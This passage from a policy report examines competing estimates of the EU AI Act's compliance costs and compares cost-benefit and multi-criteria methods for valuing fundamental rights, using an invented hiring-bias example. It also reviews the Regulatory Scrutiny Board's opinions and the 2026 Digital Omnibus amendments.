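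The official who spoke to Tech Monitor called the €400,000 firm a "truly exceptional case". The official said most of the companies concerned already have a quality management system because of product safety law, and so would have no additional costs. According to the study, however, these companies would still have to pay for upgrades and new audits.

The Commission's own estimate excluded the cost of setting up a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that including it would be "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have one. The Commission argues in the impact assessment that firms whose products undergo outside assessment have such systems, and that sellers of remote biometric identification must have them too, since no customer would risk its reputation on an unchecked product.

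The Commission's argument is reasonable for a manufacturer of lifts or medical scanners. But the proposal required a quality management system from every provider of a high-risk system, and the argument doesn't cover those that assess their own systems, such as a start-up that sells recruitment software. Renda's team had reported that when the EU tightened its rules on medical devices, many companies that made only software had to get a quality management system certified for the first time.

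For a start-up in that position, the Commission estimates a cost of €6,000 to €7,000 for the requirements and, where an outside body is involved, another €3,000 to €7,500. It concludes that the law would not create a barrier to entry for small firms, although it later concedes that some might stay out of certain markets. The study, by contrast, estimates a first-year cost of over €200,000 for a firm of 50 and warns that the initial cost could keep small firms out.

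In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, used that warning to ask the Parliament's own analysts for a substitute assessment. He questioned the 10% high-risk share and the €32 wage, and asked why nobody had counted legal advice or the investments that small firms would forgo. His questions were sound, and the study's own caveats support most of them, but his figures were less reliable. He changed Mueller's "up to" €400,000 to "at least" €400,000, which turned the study's highest cost into a minimum. He then assumed that the average small or medium-sized firm has a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, and concluded that its profits would fall by 40%. The Commission puts the average value added of such firms at €174,000 a year, so a turnover of €10 million is far from typical. An average firm could not pay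 €400,000, but it is also unlikely to be developing high-risk AI.

The Italian consultancy Intellera more usefully recalculated the costs for one hypothetical firm. In *The AI Act*, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues assume an AI provider that has 150 employees, including 50 developers, and revenue of €23.2 million, and spends 15% of that revenue on research and development.

| Scenario | Cost | Share of revenue | Full-time staff needed |
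|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The CEPS method applied to revenue | €3,977,779 | 17.3% | 70.6 |
| 2. The CEPS method applied to research and development | €610,947 | 2.7% | 10.8 |
| 3. Prices of software and actual compliance tasks | €301,200 | 1.3% | 2.75 |
| 3b. The same, with help from EU-supported centres | €229,444 | 1.0% | 2.02 |

The first scenario cannot be right, because nearly half of the firm's staff would be working on compliance. It takes a method built for a whole market, which uses revenue as a proxy for development cost, and applies it to a single company. The second scenario corrects that mistake and lowers the cost by 85%. The third abandons proportional costs. Pellegrino and colleagues say researchers still need to test their model against real firms, so the €301,200 figure is a more plausible guess, not a measurement.

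### Models that cost hundreds of millions

The gap is much wider for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other firms build into their products. The CEPS study priced an average system at €170,000, and its 2020 brief did not include such models. By the end of 2023, EU legislators were arguing over whether to regulate them. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the think tank The Future Society, estimated what it would cost developers to comply with the European Parliament's Article 28b, the strictest text under discussion.

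It priced three items for a model trained with 10²⁴ computing operations, which it took to be an investment of €60.7 million:

- Five additional staff spend three months testing the model, at San Francisco salaries (€362,500).
- Outside experts evaluate it (€101,162).
- The developer writes the technical documentation and sets up a quality management system (€360,000).

The total compliance cost is about €824,000, or 1.34% of the investment. For a model that uses a hundred times as much computing power, the investment rises to almost €2 billion, but the compliance cost rises only to €1.4 million, or 0.07%. The Future Society expects testing to take longer for more capable models but assumes that documentation and quality management cost the same.

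Applying the CEPS ratio of 17.2% to the same models gives implausibly high compliance costs of about €10 million for the smaller model and €343 million for the larger one. For GPT-4, the OpenAI model that The Future Society values at €457 million, the CEPS ratio gives €79 million, while The Future Society's method gives €1 million. The comparison is not exact, because Article 28b imposed different duties from those for high-risk systems, and The Future Society counted only work that developers weren't already doing. But no difference in duties would explain a factor of nearly 80. Most of the gap comes from the CEPS study's assumption that compliance costs rise in proportion to development costs.

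The Future Society was also advocating stricter rules, and it described its sums as back-of-the-envelope. Its quality management figure of €330,000 comes from the CEPS study's case of a firm with 100 employees and one medical device. That figure already includes up to €30,000 for product documents, which The Future Society then adds again. Neither weakness matters much here, because even if the quality management system cost ten times as much, compliance for GPT-4 would still come to less than 1% of the investment.

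### Old figures and new costs in 2025 and 2026

DIGITALEUROPE attributes its figure of €3.3 billion a year to the CEPS study, on the assumption that 10% of AI products are subject to the Act. In the study, that number is the upper estimate for the whole world in 2025, more than four times the study's EU figure. The study calculated it by applying the requirements to a tenth of all AI investment worldwide, whether or not the products are sold in Europe, so it isn't a forecast of what the Act would cost globally. By March 2026, Digital Watch was presenting the number as DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate, in *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*.

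The €31 billion figure reappeared that same month in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article for *The Parliament Magazine* by DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl (2026). The article never explains the figure, and its text gives a yearly cost of €3.3 billion, which would take more than nine years to add up to €31 billion. It also repeats the claim that compliance costs could cut AI investment by 20%. Mueller's 2021 report had both the €31 billion and the 20% figures, so the headline very probably uses his old estimate rather than a new one.

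In their letter, DIGITALEUROPE and the other associations put the initial cost for a small firm at up to €319,000. They attribute this figure to the Commission's impact assessment, but it comes from the CEPS study. They put the cost for each later year at up to €150,000, about twice the study's €71,400. They also cite an initial cost of €600,000 from a 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association.

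The associations say that this higher figure reflects real-world costs that the 2021 baseline missed, such as dedicated staff and managers' time. Bonefeld-Dahl breaks it down into €300,000 a year for operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. Most of the €600,000 would therefore recur every year, so calling it an initial cost is misleading. Because the high-risk deadlines still lay ahead, the figure can at most combine money that firms have spent on preparation with prices they expect to pay. Even so, it suggests that the study's €32 an hour and single compliance employee were on the low side.

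In October 2024, 109 DIGITALEUROPE members reported that their compliance costs in Europe had risen by 13% in five years. That figure covers every law they have to follow, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of the AI Act.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is a better test of such forecasts because firms have had to comply with it since 2018. Renda and colleagues list a 2013 forecast that it would cost the average small or medium-sized firm €3,000 to €7,200 a year. In a 2019 survey cited by the Commission, 40% of such firms had spent more than €10,000 in the first year, and 16% more than €50,000. The first year is usually the most expensive, so the forecast may be more accurate for later years, but it was too low for many firms at the start.

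Surveys of compliance spending don't capture the cost of projects that firms abandon. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety barriers. The manufacturer developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but gave up the project after looking at the documentation and testing that the AI Act would require. This is one case, chosen by a lobby group, but some firms had told Renda's team that they might react in the same way.

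## Weighing the costs of AI rules against benefits and fundamental rights

Whether the AI Act is worth having depends on both its costs and how much harm it prevents, and these figures cover only the costs. In a cost-benefit analysis, officials try to answer the question by expressing each option's costs and benefits in money and comparing them. They can instead use multi-criteria analysis, scoring each option on several criteria without converting every effect into money. The choice of method matters for a law that protects fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, because these rights have no market price.

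### One hiring rule, assessed both ways

Suppose that software employers use to sort job applications rejects 2,000 people a year because of their sex or ethnic origin (all figures here are invented). The EU could do nothing, require developers to test for bias, or require both tests and outside audits. Testing alone would cost €10 million a year and prevent 1,000 of these rejections. Testing with audits would cost €30 million a year and prevent 1,800.

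A cost-benefit analysis requires a price for one discriminatory rejection. If that price is the €6,000 in pay that a rejected applicant loses over three more months out of work, neither rule is worth its cost. But lost pay leaves out the insult and the effect on people who stop applying because they expect to be rejected. Including these effects raises the price and may change which option is best.

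| Price of one rejection | Net benefit of testing | Net benefit of testing and audits | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| €6,000 | −€4 million | −€19.2 million | No rule |
| €15,000 | €5 million | −€3 million | Testing |
| €35,000 | €25 million | €33 million | Testing and audits |

In a multi-criteria analysis, the analyst could score each option from 0 to 10 on protection and on cost. On protection, an option gets one point for every 10% of the rejections that it prevents. On cost, a free option gets 10 points and one that costs €30 million gets none.

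| Option | Protection | Cost | Total, equal weights | Total, 70% weight on protection | Total, 30% weight on protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 10 | 5.0 | 3.0 | **7.0** |
| Testing | 5 | 6.7 | **5.8** | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Testing and audits | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | **6.3** | 2.7 |

Here the weights set the trade-off between protection and cost, as the price did before. With equal weights, one point of protection (200 rejections) counts as much as one point of cost (€3 million), which implies a value of €15,000 per rejection even if nobody calculates it. Officials who use multi-criteria analysis therefore still have to value rights. Its advantage is that they can choose the weights openly, as a political judgement, and include effects they have no numbers for. They can also set a minimum level of protection, so that an option allowing too much discrimination fails regardless of its cost.

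### The dispute over pricing rights

Economists usually derive such prices from what people would be willing to pay. Renda, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and EU Policy*, explains why this can go wrong. What people will pay depends on what they can afford, so an unemployed applicant's wish for fair treatment counts for less than a rich applicant's. Their answers also depend on how the question is worded, because people demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The method also treats a euro as worth the same to everyone. Under the usual Kaldor-Hicks efficiency test, a policy passes if the winners gain more than the losers lose, even if the losers get no compensation.

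Defenders of the method, including Robert Hahn, the economist whose scorecard technique Renda had adopted, argue that it makes policy more rational, transparent and accountable. The hiring example supports them on transparency. Anyone can dispute a published price of €6,000, but if a minister chooses testing without publishing a price, nobody can see that the choice implies one between €10,000 and €25,000.

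Renda describes the legal scholar Matthew Adler as a constructive sceptic who wants to repair the method. Adler proposes a social welfare function, a formula that can give more weight to the gains and losses of worse-off people. If the analyst counted twice each euro an applicant lost, the €6,000 would become €12,000 and testing would pass. This weighting accounts for the unequal value of money, but the analyst still has to decide how much an insult matters.

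Opponents such as the legal scholar Amy Sinden look for alternatives. Renda, citing work by Sinden and two co-authors, discusses one called feasibility analysis. It applies when a law tells regulators to reduce a risk as far as feasible and does not mention costs. Regulators then look at what the available technology can do. In the hiring example, they would probably require audits, since audits are feasible, and would not need to put a price on a rejection. But critics object that the approach gives regulators no consistent guidance, and it could justify spending a great deal to prevent a few more rejections.

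### Renda's position

Renda accepts cost-benefit analysis under three conditions: officials can express at least the direct costs and benefits in money, the effects are large enough to justify the work, and the rule does not greatly change who gains and who loses. The hiring rule fails the first condition and probably the third.

Renda (2017), in *How can Sustainable Development Goals be ‘mainstreamed’ in the EU’s Better Regulation*, explains why cost-benefit analysis works in the United States but may not suit the Commission. American agencies mostly write detailed rules under laws that have already set the goals, so they mainly need to find the most efficient way to reach them. The Commission also assesses major laws, which raise ethical questions and redistribute income. Renda therefore recommends cost-benefit analysis for some of the EU's technical rules and broader methods for most major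 proposals. In the earlier chapter, he gives AI as an example of a technology that changes too fast for a single advance assessment, so officials must keep monitoring the market and revising their estimates.

He also criticises the Commission for dividing benefits by costs instead of subtracting costs from benefits. In the hiring example, at €35,000 per rejection, testing returns €3.50 for every euro spent and testing with audits returns only €2.10, yet the second option leaves society €8 million better off. Using ratios tends to favour small, cheap measures. According to Renda, the Commission chose weaker rules for this reason in its 2012 assessment of vehicle roadworthiness tests and its 2014 assessment of emissions from non-road machinery.

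In an analysis for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, *Assessment of current initiatives of the European Commission on better regulation*, Renda (2022) found that multi-criteria analysis had gradually replaced the original emphasis on cost-benefit analysis, a change he had favoured. He urged the Commission to complete the change and judge proposals by long-term goals such as sustainability, while still quantifying effects wherever possible.

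The same analysis shows that, under this approach, officials quantify too little for later evaluators to check whether their predictions were right. A prediction that a law will be "better than baseline" is almost impossible to disprove, whereas evaluators could check a prediction of 1,000 fewer discriminatory rejections by counting rejections five years later.

### How the Commission compared its options for AI

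One weakness of the AI Act's impact assessment is that the CEPS study estimated only the costs in money and described the possible harms to safety and rights in words. The European Commission then compared five options on a scale from 0 (no better than existing law) to three plus signs (much better). The table below expresses the Commission's written conclusions on that scale.

| Criterion | Voluntary label | Separate laws for specific problems | Rules for high-risk AI | The same, plus voluntary codes | Rules for all AI |
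|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and rights | 0 | + | ++ | ++ | +++ |
| Legal certainty | 0 | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Enforcement | 0 | + | ++ | ++ | +++ |
| Single market | + | + | ++ | +++ | ++ |
| Fits other EU policy | Partly | Partly | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Cost-effective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proportionate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Commission chose the fourth option, rules for high-risk AI with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. Rules for all AI would have protected people better, but the Commission expected them to cost about €3 billion in 2025, compared with €100 million to €500 million for the option it chose, not counting the cost of checking compliance. It judged that the extra protection was not worth the extra cost. That may well be right, since most AI systems pose little risk, but the Commission never estimated how much harm the wider rules would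 prevent.

The Commission's conclusions on cost-effectiveness are weaker still. It defines efficiency as a ratio of costs to benefits but has no figure for the benefits. For the voluntary label, it reasons that firms would join only if they gained from it. For separate laws, it assumes what the assessment was supposed to find out, that significant costs would arise only where the benefits justified them.

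Within the high-risk category, the Commission puts rights first. It gives the example of recruitment software that would be profitable only if the developer did not have to stop it from discriminating against women, and writes that the right to equal treatment prevails over the lost business. The right works like the minimum level of protection in a multi-criteria analysis, which lost profit cannot offset. Outside the high-risk category, how far the protection extends depends on cost.

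### The €294.9 billion benefit

The impact assessment cites one very large economic benefit in a footnote, which refers to an estimate that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. The estimate comes from Evas (2020), *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, a study for the European Parliament.

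Evas compared common EU action with a baseline in which the EU took none. Consultants asked a small group of experts how common rules would affect investment, productivity, demand for products, and labour supply and demand. They entered the answers into a model of the whole economy to calculate the effect on GDP. The €294.9 billion is the upper result. Evas calls the results "initial, indicative" and says they need further checking.

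The estimate therefore measures the gain from having one set of rules for the whole EU. Evas did not assess what those rules would require, and the AI Act had not yet been proposed. The estimate also excludes the value of preventing discrimination or injuries. For these reasons, dividing it by the CEPS study's total cost of €1.45 billion does not show that the Act returns €200 for every euro spent.

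Some of the detailed results also raise doubts. The largest gain, up to 3.3%, goes to arts, entertainment and recreation, which was not among the eight sectors the study used for its estimate for the whole economy. Employment in construction rises by up to 9.3%, but it is hard to see why common rules on AI ethics would have such an effect.

### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's opinions on the AI Act

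The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first draft of the impact assessment after a meeting on 16 December 2020. Both of its opinions appear in *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence* (2021). In the first, the Board complained that the draft discussed the legal form of the options but said little about their content, and did not justify the list of high-risk systems or the choice of four practices to ban. It also asked how much the law would cost for the systems it covered, whether these costs would keep small firms out of the market, and whether developers would move high-risk AI outside Europe.

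The Commission resubmitted the draft on 23 February 2021 and received a positive opinion. The Board still found that officials had not justified their cost figures or given sources for them. It told them to explain where and why they departed from the supporting study, and to discuss whether help for small firms would offset the fixed costs.

The published assessment names the CEPS study as its source and shows the main deductions. It discusses the support for small firms but does not quantify it, and concludes that this support would not fully offset the costs. The estimate of staff needed at EU level rose from five in the table attached to the Board's opinion to ten in the final text.

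The Board did not ask for an estimate of the benefits in either opinion. The table attached to the second opinion lists "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "not quantifiable", and the Board simply took note of it. Officials could have quantified some of these benefits without putting a monetary value on them, for example by estimating how many people apply for jobs through automated systems and how often such systems discriminate. The Commission itself plans, once the law applies, to count breaches of fundamental rights and measure the share of citizens they affect.

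### Risk classes and product safety

The legal scholar Martin Ebers objects that the Act sorts AI systems into risk classes without weighing their risks against their benefits. The Commission selects high-risk uses by how likely and severe the harm is. Software that detects cancer early can therefore face the same requirements as software that ranks job applicants.

The best reply is that a high-risk label only requires the developer to take precautions and does not ban the system. Even a very beneficial system can do harm that precautions would prevent. For medical devices, the European Commission also expected the AI requirements to form part of the existing assessment of a device's overall risks and benefits. The reply fails where the requirements are expensive enough to keep a useful system off the market, and nobody has estimated how often that would happen.

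Other legal scholars object that the Act treats fundamental rights as a matter of product safety. A laboratory can test whether a lift stops when its cable breaks, but it cannot settle whether recruitment software discriminates unlawfully, because that also depends on who applies, how the employer uses the ranking, and whether a court accepts the employer's reasons. The Commission conceded that outside assessment would protect rights better than checks by the developer, but proposed letting most developers check their own systems.

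In the Act's defence, its product rules add to discrimination law rather than replace it. A rejected applicant can rarely prove what happened inside the software, so the records the rules require developers to keep may be the only evidence available to a court or an authority. This is a strong argument for the documentation requirement, but a weaker one for relying on the developer's own conclusion that the system is fair.

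### Impact assessments since the AI Act

Other assessments from these years also cover costs better than benefits. Anglmayer, Capdevila Penalva and colleagues (2025), in *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments*, reviewed 143 assessments that the Commission published between December 2019 and November 2024. Officials quantified costs in 42% of them and benefits in 26%. Researchers found far higher shares for 2009, but the two reviews used different samples and criteria, so the difference does not prove a decline. The European Parliament's analysts rated the assessments 3.5 out of 5 on average and found economic effects better covered than social and environmental ones.

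Effects on innovation get even less attention, although they could count as a benefit or a cost of a law. In *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle*, Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues (2026) examined whether officials follow the innovation principle, a Commission commitment to consider how new laws affect innovation. Of 219 assessments from 2020 to 2025, only 40 explicitly assessed effects on research and innovation. Of the 41 assessments they compared more closely, only seven gave even partial figures for these effects, and the AI Act's was not one of the seven.

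Quantifying benefits can also go wrong. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contains three opinions on the assessment of a planned law to expand Europe's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud providers. The first, after a meeting on 14 January 2026, was negative, partly because the ratios of benefits to costs were "not plausible". The second was also negative. Officials had admitted that some assumptions were arbitrary, such as how much market share European providers would gain, and the Board found that these assumptions seemed to drive the results. It also found that the officials had left out costs of moving to new providers. The third opinion was positive, but the Board still wanted the cost of moving data and software included in the totals.

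In its first opinion, the Board told officials to put a value only on benefits they could clearly link to the proposed measures. The €294.9 billion figure would fail that test. The Board accepted an AI Act assessment with no figures for the benefits but twice rejected another assessment with poor figures, so officials may conclude that it is safer to give none. Two cases are too few to show that officials draw that conclusion, especially since the Board had other objections to both drafts.

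### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. They became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect three days later (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The main change is a delay of 16 months for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the law.

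The amendments also add protection by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The Commission published a staff document with a simpler analysis of costs and benefits instead of a full impact assessment. It argued that the changes were targeted and technical and left no real alternatives to compare. Renda and colleagues report the Commission's estimate that its wider package of changes to digital law would save at least €5 billion by the end of 2029, but they give no separate figure for AI. The Commission also expected the AI amendments to cut the time small and medium-sized firms spend on compliance by up to 30%.

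Renda and colleagues list lower costs, clearer rules and better conditions for innovation as effects of the package, but no loss of protection. In the invented hiring example, delaying the testing rule by 16 months would save developers €13.3 million and allow about 1,330 discriminatory rejections that testing would have prevented. An estimate of savings includes only the €13.3 million, so any delay looks like a gain.

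In 2022 Renda proposed a stricter standard for cutting regulation, under which the Commission should remove only those costs it can cut without reducing a law's benefits. Merging two reports that contain the same information would meet that standard. Postponing a requirement to test for bias would meet it only if developers could not yet have complied properly anyway. In the 2026 study, Renda and his co-authors did not apply this standard to the omnibus. They judged instead whether the package encouraged innovation, and found that it did so in spirit.

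The EU's data protection authorities examined the possible loss of protection but did not estimate its size. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted while the amendments were still a proposal, accepted that some reasons for the delay were at least partly objective but raised concerns about its effect on fundamental rights. The authorities also opposed dropping a registration duty. Under the original Act, developers must enter a system with a listed use in a public database even if they consider it not to be high-risk. The authorities warned that without this duty, developers would have an incentive to claim the exemption too readily, and neither the public nor regulators could easily see their reasons.
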